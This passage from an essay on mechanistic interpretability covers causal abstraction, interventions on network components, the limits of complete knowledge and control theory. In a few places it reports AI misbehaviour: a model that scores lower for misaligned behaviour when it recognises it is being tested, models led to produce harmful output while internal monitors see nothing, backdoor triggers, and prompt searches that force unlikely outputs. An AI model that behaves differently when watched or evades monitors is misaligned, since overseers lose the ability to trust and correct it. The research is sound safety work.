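If x, y and z can each be any whole number from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source inputs. If the network gives the predicted answer for 930,000 of those pairs, its score is 0.93.

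A component that does nothing would still score 6.7%, because in that share of these swaps the base and the source have the same value of S, and the hypothesis correctly predicts that the answer won't change. If there were only two possible outputs, such as true and false, it would match the predictions far more often. A score therefore means little until we know what a component that does nothing would score on the same swaps.

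Geiger and colleagues treat this accuracy as one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction. Defining a measure means choosing how to compare the predicted and actual results, how often to test each intervention, and how to summarize the comparisons in one number. In one of their examples, a high-level model that can add only multiples of ten stands in for a model that adds any whole numbers. If we round 17 and 25 down to 10 and 20, the simple model gives 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The simple model is 10 too low for 45 of every 100 combinations of last digits and exactly right for the rest, so its accuracy is 55%, its average error is 4.5, and its maximum error is 10. In 2019, Beckers and colleagues proposed using the maximum, which suits someone who has to guarantee a result, whereas the average suits someone who can tolerate occasional mistakes.

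Geiger and colleagues think the right measure depends on the purpose. They suggest that safety might require a perfect match on some kinds of input and only a rough match on others.

### Finding a variable that is spread over many units

In the addition example, the researcher already had a component to test. Often there is no obvious candidate, because the network spreads S over many units that also carry other things. A made-up network with two hidden units shows the problem:

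a = 0.6S − 0.8z,  b = 0.8S + 0.6z

output = 1.4b − 0.2a

Substituting the first line into the second gives S + z, so the network adds correctly. On the base (1, 2, 3), a is −0.6 and b is 4.2. On the source (4, 5, 6), a is 0.6 and b is 10.8. Taking only a from the source gives 5.76, taking only b gives 15.24, and taking both gives 15, so no choice of units gives 12.

But the two units together still encode S, because S = 0.6a + 0.8b. S is the position of the activations along a direction that mixes the two units, and it is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. To change S alone, the researcher moves the base activations six steps along that direction, which adds 3.6 to a and 4.8 to b. Now a is 3 and b is 9, so the output is 12.6 − 0.6 = 12.

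The general formula for such a swap is

h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

where h is the list of activations and the columns of R are one or more directions at right angles to each other, each of length one. The bracket gives the difference between source and base along those directions. Adding it replaces the base's position with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to the directions alone.

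In a real layer with hundreds of units, nobody can find the right directions by inspection. Distributed alignment search finds them by training. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the method as follows:

1. Choose a layer and the number of directions that S may occupy.
2. Start with a guess at the directions.
3. Pick a base and a source, and use the high-level model to work out the predicted answer, such as 12.
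4. Swap the activations along the current directions and run the rest of the network.
5. Measure how little probability the network gave to the predicted answer.
6. Adjust the directions slightly so that it would give that answer more probability, and repeat with other pairs.

The search changes only the directions, not the network's weights. It needs many pairs, because a wrong direction can pass a single test. In the two-unit network, the direction that moves a by 9 for every −13 in b also gives 12 for the pair above, but with the source (4, 6, 1) it gives 6.4 instead of 13. The researcher should also measure the final accuracy on pairs that the search didn't use, since the directions may work only on the pairs it did use.

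The method's best-known early success was on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, with separate units for each pair. They provided code to check that it passes every test, including 531,441 in which both intermediate results are taken from other inputs. In a network trained on the task, no grouping of units that researchers tried fitted the algorithm, but rotating the activations in one layer was enough to reveal it, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

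A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store each symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern, and no rotation can separate the position from the symbol itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. A more flexible map could find variables like these, but if the map is unrestricted, nearly every algorithm fits nearly every network.

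### Adding variables to a high-level model

A researcher can extend a high-level model step by step. The simplest model of the adding network has no internal variables:

output = x + y + z

The first model predicts only what happens when someone changes the input. Adding S gives a second model, which makes the same predictions and also predicts the results of swaps at C. Adding a variable for the component that carries z gives a third model, which also predicts the results of changing that component, alone or together with C.

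Each of these models is an abstraction of the next. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that an abstraction of an abstraction is itself an abstraction of the original system. So if the third model passes its tests, everything the researcher learned from the first two is still correct. As with the earlier example of explanations with nested ranges, a later discovery adds correct predictions without removing any, which is the clearest sense in which knowledge of a network can accumulate.

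However, two models that pass separately don't always combine into one that passes. The combined model makes predictions about changing S and z together, which tests of each variable alone don't cover. A researcher who joins two partial accounts therefore has to run new experiments on the combination.

### Using different models for different inputs

A hypothesis may also fail because the network does different things with different inputs. In an early response to this problem, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for the largest set of inputs on which the hypothesis holds perfectly. They took 1,000 examples from a task about whether one sentence follows from another, linked two examples if swaps between them had the predicted result in both directions, and searched for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. Pîslar and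 colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same set.

Their alternative assigns different high-level models to different groups of inputs. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. For each of its 12 layers, they used distributed alignment search to test whether the layer carried x, y or z separately, the sum of some pair, or the total.

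They could find x, y and z separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total by the eleventh. In between, no informative hypothesis fitted every swap, though "x + y" and "z alone" did better than the others. This makes sense for a model that processes the numbers from left to right, since x is available to it at y but z is not. The hypothesis that a layer carries the total fitted every swap at every layer, even where the three numbers were still separate. This is because a swap that moves all the relevant information together always produces the source's answer, as with the component that holds x and y side by side. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this hypothesis trivial and give no credit for it.

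They then divided up the inputs at the seventh layer. For each hypothesis, they recorded how well swaps worked between each pair of inputs. A program then built a group for each hypothesis, starting with the inputs whose swaps worked with the most others and adding more as long as the group's average accuracy stayed above a set minimum. It assigned the largest group to its hypothesis and repeated the process with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end went to the trivial hypothesis. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs assigned to the other hypotheses the strength of the combined model.

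On the addition task, combinations covered more inputs than single hypotheses when the minimum accuracy was between 0.9 and 1, and the advantage disappeared at 0.8. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Small trained on logic problems such as "not (x and not y)", which had 64 possible inputs:

| Minimum accuracy | Single hypotheses | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Half of the inputs or fewer | 75% for one combination, 88% for another |
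| 0.8 | All inputs | All inputs |

The researchers considered two ways of solving the problems, one that works out the bracket first and one that moves the "not" inside it first. As the bottom row shows, hypotheses from both methods covered every input at an accuracy of 0.8, so that score could not distinguish between the methods. At an accuracy of 1, the combined models covered most inputs, while any single hypothesis left at least half uncovered.

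Combining models has drawbacks that the strength score doesn't measure. The program chose the groups using the same swaps it then scored them on. This is less of a problem than usual because the researchers tested every possible input. But the result is a list of which inputs belong to which group, so a task with too many inputs to list would need a rule for assigning new ones. The scores also cover only swaps within a group, so they don't measure what happens when the base is in one group and the source is in another.

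A combined model also gets longer with each group of inputs. If every few inputs had their own model, the combination might be perfectly accurate but no easier to use than a table of results. Two or three groups are reasonable if they cover most of the inputs, but a researcher should report the number of groups next to the accuracy.

### Why its defenders think abstraction captures computation

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation. One early answer was that the system's states must follow each other in the same order as the steps of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this made computation trivial, because someone could match the states of almost any object to almost any program.

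In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues propose a stricter condition. A system carries out an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, once someone has suitably redescribed the system's variables, for example by rotating them. The system has to respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts, not just go through a matching sequence of states.

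Their argument for this starts from Woodward's view of explanation, on which explaining behaviour by an algorithm means using the algorithm to answer what-if questions. Once an abstraction is verified, we can use it to answer every such question that can be put in terms of the high-level model. They compare the high-level model to a map that shows where to intervene and what will happen.

The same experiments support claims about what a component represents. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation, based on earlier work by Harding. The component must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the component must be able to be wrong about it. The addition experiment can provide evidence of all three. C's state varies with x + y, and the network uses that state to produce its answer. After the swap, C is in its state for 9 although the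 first two numbers add up to 3, and the network gives the wrong answer we would expect from that mistake.

This account has difficulty with a network that follows the simple addition algorithm on every input except (7, 7, 7). Strictly speaking, the network carries out a slightly different algorithm with that exception written in. Geiger and colleagues accept this, but suggest that the simple algorithm may sometimes be the better explanation, for instance if a larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. The combined models instead make the description more complicated to improve its accuracy. Someone who wants to understand the network might prefer the simple algorithm, but controlling the network on (7, 7, 7) requires the version with the exception.

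Geiger and colleagues also accept that an algorithm can meet their condition without being a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after more training, and many tasks have no precise limits. An abstraction that holds for one fixed set of inputs doesn't show what will happen in these cases. Geiger and colleagues argue that predicting this requires knowing more about how the system works and learns.

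### What control a verified abstraction provides

Suppose the addition hypothesis passes every test, for all numbers from 1 to 10 and all swaps between runs. An operator can then choose the network's answer. To get 15 when z is 3, they replace C's activation with one from any run in which x + y = 12.

The operator can also use the high-level model to work out which answers they can produce, without running the network again or knowing how the rest of it works. S can be anything from 2 to 20, so if z is 3, they can produce any answer from 5 to 23. If they want the same answer for all 1,000 inputs, and can adjust the swap to suit z, they can choose anything from 12 to 21. They can't always get 11, because that would require S to be 1 when z is 10, and they can't always get 22, because that would require S to be 21 when z is 1. This gives the operator control in the full sense defined earlier,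 without any errors.

This control has limits, which come from what the tests covered:

- **Interventions.** The tests used activations from real runs. No run has S = 30, so the map has no state for it. If the operator steers the network by adding a fixed amount to C, the result may also be a state without a label, and the abstraction makes no prediction about it.
- **Inputs.** The tests used sums of three numbers from 1 to 10, written in one format. They don't show what a swap would do with larger numbers, or with "four plus five plus six".
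- **Outputs.** The high-level model has one output, the sum. If the network also translates French, a swap at C might damage its translations, and no test of the addition hypothesis would detect this.
- **Weights.** More training could move S to another component or remove it, so the operator would have to test the network again.

Geiger and colleagues describe the control as perfect, but only for questions that can be answered using the high-level model. This limit matters because a safety claim about a chatbot might involve a much broader range of interventions, inputs and outputs than researchers have tested.

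If the abstraction is only approximate, it may also be less accurate on the swaps an operator chooses than on the random swaps used in the test. To get 21 when z is 1, the operator needs S to be 20, which only sources that begin with 10 and 10 provide. Those are 1% of all sources, so the network could fail on every one of them and still score 0.99.

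## The case that knowledge of a model's internals can never be complete

The addition experiment gave an operator control over one component, for one task, on numbers from 1 to 10. Pessimists about interpretability doubt that results like this can ever add up to knowledge of a whole model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. The pessimists' arguments are about prediction on arbitrary inputs, which a complete account also requires. They make three independent arguments, based on the number of possible experiments, the kind of evidence that experiments provide, and the variety of mechanisms that can produce one behaviour.

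### Too many combinations to test

Switching off one attention head in GPT-2 Small shows what that head contributes while the other 143 work normally. It may contribute something different when some of the others are off too. The argument from number builds on this:

1. A complete account has to predict what happens when someone changes several components at once.
2. Experiments on single components don't settle this, because components can interact.
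3. Each extra component doubles the number of combinations, so in a large network nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them.
4. Therefore, testing can never produce a complete account of a large network.

The numbers for GPT-2 Small, on a single input, are:

| Heads switched off together | Combinations | Time needed at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 487,344 | 8 minutes |
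| 4 | 17,178,876 | 5 hours |
| Any number | about 2 × 10⁴³ | about 7 × 10³² years |

A computer a million billion times faster would still need about 50 million times the age of the universe to finish the last row. If the experimenter can also run each head at half strength, the number of combinations rises to 3¹⁴⁴, or about 5 × 10⁶⁸. Heads may also not be the right units to count. Sharkey and colleagues report that single heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers.

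The best reply is that a rule can cover results no one has measured, just as the rule for multiplication covers pairs of ten-digit numbers no one has multiplied. If the effects of switching off heads added up, researchers could work out all 2 × 10⁴³ results for an input from 145 runs, one with every head on and one for each head with only that head off. If heads interacted only in pairs, 10,441 runs would be enough. Researchers have to test whether real networks come close to either case.

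In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) proves a general result of this kind for systems of on/off variables. If each variable has only a few direct causes and follows a rule from a fixed list, a short description determines the result of every intervention. The description lists the variables in causal order, with the direct causes and the rule for each. For 144 variables with at most five direct causes each and 16 possible rules, Emadi's method gives a description of about 5,600 bits, or 700 bytes. An intervention can leave each variable alone, force it on or force it off, so this description determines the results of about 5 × 10⁶⁸ interventions.

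A neural network doesn't fit these conditions well, because a typical unit has hundreds of direct causes and can take more than two values. But the network's weights are a description that covers every intervention, and GPT-2 Small has only about 124 million of them. We can therefore infer very little from the number of possible interventions about how long a complete description has to be. We don't yet know whether a network has a description short enough for people to use.

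Researchers can also prove claims about many inputs at once. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in image-recognition networks, where a circuit is a part of the network that researchers think is responsible for a behaviour. They connected the network to a copy of the circuit so that both received the same image, then used a verification program to search a continuous region of images for one that made their outputs differ by more than a set amount. If the program proves that no such image exists, the circuit matches the network to within that amount throughout the region, which contains infinitely many images.

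Their searches for small circuits don't try every combination either. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of components, with the number itself, or with its square, depending on how strong a guarantee the researcher wants. For 144 components, that means roughly 8, 144 or 21,000 checks.

These shortcuts can miss smaller circuits, as Hadad and colleagues show with a toy network. The network combines its components by "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The correct output is the second input, x₂. A circuit with three components, carrying x₂, x₁ and x₁, gives the right answer because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so a search that removes components one at a time will stop there. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that still works. The guarantees about inputs are also limited,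 since a proof about small alterations to certain images doesn't cover all images.

A good description may also be hard to find even if one exists. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports proofs that understanding a cognitive system through its circuits remains computationally hard even without many of the practical obstacles, and that approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty. Such proofs usually concern the worst cases, so a particular trained network may be much easier to understand. The argument from number therefore rules out reaching complete knowledge by listing results, but not by finding rules.

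### Pearl's ladder and the causal hierarchy theorem

The second argument is meant to work even against someone who has carried out every possible experiment. Pearl sorts causal questions onto three rungs of a ladder. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to a chatbot that refuses some requests:

| Rung | Example |
|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations tend to occur when the chatbot refuses? |
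| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often it refuses? |
| Counterfactual | The chatbot has just complied with a harmful request. Would it have refused this request if those activations had been different? |

Pearl's rule in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that answering a question requires information from the same rung or a higher one. The barometer example showed why associations aren't enough to answer questions about interventions. An example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows why information about interventions isn't always enough to answer counterfactual questions.

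Suppose that a trial assigns a treatment by tossing a coin, and that half of the patients recover in both groups. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Half of the patients | The other half | Recovery if all are treated | Recovery if none are treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment does nothing | Recover either way | Die either way | 50% | 50% |
| The treatment reverses the outcome | Recover only if treated | Recover only if untreated | 50% | 50% |

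No trial of the treatment can distinguish these explanations, however many patients take part. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway if the treatment does nothing, but would have lived without it if the treatment reverses the outcome. Nobody can go back and withhold the treatment from that patient to find out which is true.

The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this example. A higher rung "collapses" to a lower one, for a given system, if every causal model that matches the system on all the lower-rung facts also matches it on all the higher-rung facts. If counterfactuals collapsed to interventions, experiments would settle every counterfactual question. According to the theorem, almost no system has a collapse between any two rungs. Collapses are possible, but a causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having one.

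To prove this, Bareinboim and colleagues show how to build rivals to a given model. Every model has a rival that matches all its observations but differs on some intervention, so observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention. For counterfactuals, they take two settings of the hidden factors that lead to different responses and swap the responses with a small probability. With suitable adjustments, the rival gives the same results in every experiment but different answers to some questions about what would have happened in individual cases.

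The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The system has finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values.
- Causes don't run in loops, so the hidden factors fix the value of every variable.
- Any causal model with the same observed variables counts as a possible rival, however odd its mechanisms.

In some exceptional cases, experiments do settle all the counterfactuals. If X is a fair coin toss and Y copies it, any model that fits the experiments must have Y copy X in every case. Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible. Scientists can often climb the ladder by adding assumptions, such as which variables directly affect which others. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a related theorem, that causal inference without substantive assumptions works only for a "meager"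 set of models, one that is very small in a topological sense.

Emadi measures how much can remain unknown about a system's counterfactuals after every possible experiment that sets variables to chosen values. In one family of systems with 40 on/off variables, about a million different sets of counterfactual answers fit all the results.

Applied to neural networks, the argument is:

1. Researchers learn about a network by observing it and by intervening on it.
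2. A complete account has to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular harmful answer would have appeared with a certain component switched off.
3. For almost every causal system, the results of all observations and interventions leave some counterfactual questions open.
4. Therefore, no series of experiments can produce a complete account.

This leaves out a difference between networks and patients. The trial couldn't settle what would have happened to the patient because the doctors couldn't see or reproduce the factors that decided how that patient would respond. In a network, the corresponding factors are the input, the weights and any random numbers used to pick words, and a developer can save all of them. The developer can then rerun the same request with a component switched off to find out whether the chatbot would have refused without it.

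The theorem is about what someone can infer from data without knowing the mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues say that anyone who knows the mechanisms fully can compute the answers on all three rungs. Computing counterfactuals requires a system's equations or some of their properties, as Pearl's short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* states, and a network comes with its equations.

The argument still applies when researchers don't use this advantage. Suppose a chatbot refuses 50 of 100 borderline requests, and still refuses 50 when a developer switches off one component. Switching it off may have changed no decisions, or it may have reversed all 100. The developer can tell which if they kept the result for each request, but if they kept only the averages, they are in the same position as the doctors. Either way, they can't tell how the component affects a new request without running that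 request or relying on an assumption.

The gap also remains for high-level models, which simplify a more detailed system. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains a version of the theorem for these models. A simplified model that matches the detailed system on one rung is generally not guaranteed to match it on the rung above. Some counterfactual questions also involve people. A developer can rerun a chatbot's half of a conversation with a different reply, but can't rerun the user to see what they would have typed next.

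Joshi and colleagues are more cautious than this reply suggests, and consider most counterfactual claims in interpretability hard to verify. Their caution seems right for claims about concepts. To test whether a model would have refused if it had "represented harm" differently, someone has to specify which activations would change and what would stay fixed. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable results.

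### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Even if a developer knows exactly why a model behaved as it did on every request so far, the model may produce the same behaviour in a different way on the next request. Philosophers call a state or process multiply realizable if different underlying arrangements can produce it. A cash register, for example, can add in base ten or in binary.

*Management of Substrate-sensitive ai capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses this idea against what it calls the causal-mechanistic paradigm. This is the belief that researchers can break an AI system into smaller causal parts and use them to build precise explanations of its behaviour. The argument can be put as follows:

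1. Many different internal states and mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.
2. A list of known mechanisms predicts the behaviour only when one of them is at work.
3. The list itself gives no assurance that there are no others, and changes to the system can create more.
4. Therefore, a list of mechanisms may fail to cover the behaviour, however long it gets.

The series cites experiments in which researchers deliberately got models to produce harmful output while their activations looked harmless to internal monitors. It also cites self-repair, in which a network partly makes up for a disabled layer.

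Other examples concern changes to the whole system. A developer might learn to detect planning in a model's activations, and someone might then connect the model to an external memory where it can store its plans. New designs can also make old tools less useful. Researchers had to adapt their existing methods to study Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to design a chip that could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the circuit were essential even though they had no connection to the path from input to output. They worked through electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts, so an engineer who listed mechanisms from the wiring diagram would have missed them.

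But different mechanisms may have something in common that a single high-level variable can capture. In the toy network, where the size output is h₁ + h₂, a monitor that checks whether h₁ = 3 detects a size of 3 when the input is 3 but misses it when the input is −3. A monitor that checks whether h₁ + h₂ = 3 detects both, along with any other combination an operator could create, such as h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2. Causal abstraction allows this because an alignment map can give many internal states the same label.

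Something similar may explain why researchers sometimes find several directions for one concept. Joshi and colleagues suggest that probes trained on different data can each find part of a larger subspace, a set of directions that together represent the concept. The apparently growing list of mechanisms could then be several incomplete descriptions of one variable.

However, the high-level variable can't just be another name for the behaviour. "Whatever state makes the model produce harmful text" covers every mechanism by definition, but it doesn't specify what a monitor should detect. For much the same reason, Pîslar and colleagues gave no credit to the hypothesis that a layer carries the final total. Researchers need a description of the variable in terms of activations that they can check before the behaviour occurs, and that also identifies mechanisms they haven't seen yet. Multiple realizability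 leaves open whether such a variable exists.

Changes to the system are a somewhat different problem. A complete account of one model, with fixed weights and no external memory, stays complete when someone builds another model, though it doesn't apply to the new one. If the model gains a memory, researchers can usually read it and can include it in the system they study. Every change to the system requires more work, so the knowledge may go out of date faster than researchers can renew it.

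### Practice, principle and proof

"Never complete" can mean that people can't finish an account of a model's internals in practice, that they can't finish one in principle, or that they can't know whether they have finished.

The counting argument shows that nobody can finish a table of every combination in practice. How far this limit applies to other kinds of account depends on the regularities in the network and the tools for finding them, and researchers can investigate both. A better search method could make a task that is now impossible manageable in the same network.

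None of the three arguments establishes the much stronger claim that complete knowledge of a fixed network is impossible in principle. Language models accept inputs of limited length and store activations with limited precision, so the number of possible inputs and settings is finite, though enormous. Someone with unlimited time could try all of them. However, a complete account also has to be usable, and some systems have no short description. Emadi constructs an example with two layers of on/off variables, in which each variable in the upper layer may or may not affect each variable in the lower one. All these systems look identical to someone who only observes them, because the variables all switch on and off together and are on half the time. With 100 variables in each layer there are 10,000 possible links, and for a typical system no description of what interventions do is much shorter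 than 10,000 bits, one for each link. At least part of a large trained network might also have no short description. The adding network did have one, so researchers have to investigate each network and behaviour separately.

The claim that people can't know whether an account is complete has the best support. One wrong prediction shows that an account is incomplete, but correct predictions on a sample of inputs don't show that it is complete. If an account makes correct predictions for 3,000 requests chosen at random, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. For a chatbot that receives a million requests a day, that could still mean nearly 1,000 wrong predictions a day. The sample also provides no such assurance about other kinds of requests, which might trigger a mechanism that nobody has seen.

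This too has exceptions, since the researchers who trained GPT-2 Small to add could test every input, and a verification program can sometimes prove that a claim holds throughout a region. Neither method yet covers everything people might type into a large chatbot. A developer deciding whether to release one therefore has to plan for failures the account doesn't predict, even if the account is complete.

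## The case that control does not need complete knowledge

Developers have to decide what to do with a model even when they can't be sure that an account of it is complete. One option is to choose a specific task, set a standard for it, and test whether people can make the model meet that standard, even if they understand little about its internals. Some interpretability researchers now judge their own work this way. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to make systems behave as intended, explains why this approach can succeed with very little knowledge and when it should fail.

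### Judging interpretability by results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how their team shifted over the previous year from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on problems they consider critical to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They measure progress by proxy tasks, which are testable substitutes for a goal that is hard to test directly. They also advise researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and to design more complex ones only when those have failed.

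In one test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the score rose to 8%. This simple method didn't require them to know how the model recognizes tests, though they did need to rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would raise the score.

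*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, cites this result to support the pragmatic approach. But the reviewer thinks Nanda and colleagues haven't explained how a researcher would notice if a proxy task stopped tracking the real goal. Such a failure would be a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people start optimizing for it.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader standard. It calls interpretability work actionable if the findings guide decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability and that people would not otherwise have made. Work is more actionable when the action it proposes is more concrete and when researchers have better tested whether that action helps. For example, a procedure for editing a stated fact in a model's weights is more concrete than the vague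 claim that a finding "could inform safety research".

Several of their tests correspond to parts of the definition of control used here. Testing whether a result generalizes to other inputs and models addresses the range of conditions, and testing whether an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact addresses side effects. Another test is whether the method beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting or extra training. A developer who wants a model to refuse more harmful requests has no reason to steer activations if a better-worded instruction works as well.

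Orgad and colleagues doubt that testing from the outside could ever rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and they argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability. Judging by results therefore doesn't settle how much knowledge of internals a given result requires.

Some researchers object that curiosity-driven work shouldn't have to justify itself in this way. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want to use actionability as a yardstick and don't require every project to be useful at once. The objection is a good reason to fund exploratory research, but it doesn't show that this research must be finished before models can be controlled.

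### How feedback can replace knowledge

Suppose that an output y depends on a setting u:

y = g·u + d

Here g is the strength of the setting's effect and d is the combined effect of everything else. An operator wants y to equal a target r but doesn't know g or d. They try a setting, measure the output, and correct the setting in proportion to the error:

u ← u + k(r − y)

The operator chooses k. If the error is e = r − y before a correction, then afterwards it is

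r − g(u + ke) − d = e − kge = (1 − kg)e

Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − kg, and the error shrinks to nothing whenever 0 < kg < 2. If g = 2 and k = 0.25, it halves each time. With d = 3, a target of 10 and a starting setting of 0, the first rounds are:

| Round | Setting u | Output y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.625 | 8.25 | 1.75 |
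| 3 | 3.0625 | 9.125 | 0.875 |

The output is within 0.1 of the target after seven rounds. The same k works for many other values of g:

| g | Error multiplied by | Result with k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | Within 0.1 after 32 rounds |
| 2 | 0.5 | Within 0.1 after 7 rounds |
| 6 | −0.5 | Overshoots each time, but within 0.1 after 7 rounds |
| 8 | −1 | Swings between 7 too low and 7 too high forever |
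| 10 | −1.5 | Error grows |
| −2 | 1.5 | Error grows |

The operator needs to know only that g is positive and less than 8. If the upper limit were 80, they could choose k = 0.025 and wait longer. They don't need to know anything about d, as long as it stays fixed or changes slowly.

Someone who knew g and d exactly could set u to 3.5 and hit the target at once. But if d then fell from 3 to −1 without their noticing, the output would fall to 6 and stay there, while an operator using feedback would see the error and correct it. The operator using feedback still needs some causal knowledge, because knowing the sign of g means knowing that raising u raises y, which is interventional knowledge. But they don't need to know the rest of the equation.

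An operator without complete knowledge must instead be able to measure the output, try repeatedly, and tolerate errors. A chatbot can rewrite a story that is too formal, but a better second answer doesn't help if it has already given someone instructions for making a weapon.

The measurement also has to be accurate. If an instrument always reads 2 too high, the rule brings the reading to 10 while the true output is 8, and the readings don't reveal the error. Similarly, a research programme can do well on a proxy task that has drifted away from its goal, and the results on that task won't reveal the problem.

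AI companies already rely on feedback when they train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as a control loop, in which the ratings are the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. The training changes behaviour without anyone having to identify the components responsible, but it can correct only the faults that the ratings reflect.

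Feedback can't reach a target that no allowed setting produces. In the toy network, size = h₁ + max(0, −x), which is the same equation with g = 1 and d = max(0, −x). If the target size is 5 and x = −3, the feedback rule finds the right setting, h₁ = 2, even though the operator hasn't been told x. If x = −8 and negative settings are forbidden, the rule gets stuck at h₁ = 0, which gives a size of 8.

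### What prompts can make a model do

A system's reachable set is the set of outputs that permitted control inputs can make it produce. When x = −8 and only settings of zero or more are permitted, the toy network's reachable set is every size from 8 upwards. For a chatbot, the control input is usually a prompt.

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, gave an early definition of controllability for language models. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost certainly within a limited number of steps. "Meaningful" here covers roughly what someone could have written on the internet. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in this sense, but the conclusion rests partly on their postulate that such a model can be run backwards from any meaning to a prompt that produces it. They also treat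 the conclusion as a warning, because whoever writes the prompts has this control, and an adversary could use it to make the chatbot produce any meaningful sentence. A developer may therefore want some outputs to be impossible to reach with any prompt.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured reachability by experiment. They took short passages from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the target the model's top choice when placed before the passage. They tested three models of that time, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b:

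| Target token | Share reachable with ten tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| The one that really came next | Over 97% |
| One of the model's own 75 likeliest | At least 85% |
| Any token, likely or not (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A developer therefore can't assume that no prompt will elicit an output just because the model rarely produces it. The reported percentages are minimums, since a better search might find prompts that were missed.

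To show that something is unreachable, Bhargava and colleagues used the weights. An attention layer mixes information from the prompt with information from the passage. Suppose that the passage alone pushes the layer's output away from a target, by a distance D at right angles to it. No prompt of k tokens can cancel this push if

D > k·γ

where γ is a limit calculated from the passage, the layer's weights and the largest permitted size of the prompt's internal representation. The limit grows with k, so longer prompts can reach more. The theorem covers a single attention layer, and a whole model has many layers with other operations between them. Even so, it shows what knowledge of internals can add: searching can find a prompt that works, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

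Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask a more practical question and treat the model as a black box. The experimenter first chooses the permitted inputs, a set of possible openings for the conversation, and a way of scoring the result, such as a program that rates formality from 0 to 1. A set of scores is controllable if every opening allows the user to reach every score in it. Their method is:

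1. Pick an opening at random.
2. Hold many conversations from it, with control inputs chosen at random, and score the model's output after a fixed number of turns.
3. Count a score as reachable if it lies within a chosen margin of a score that occurred.
4. Repeat with other openings, and keep only the scores that were reachable from all of them.

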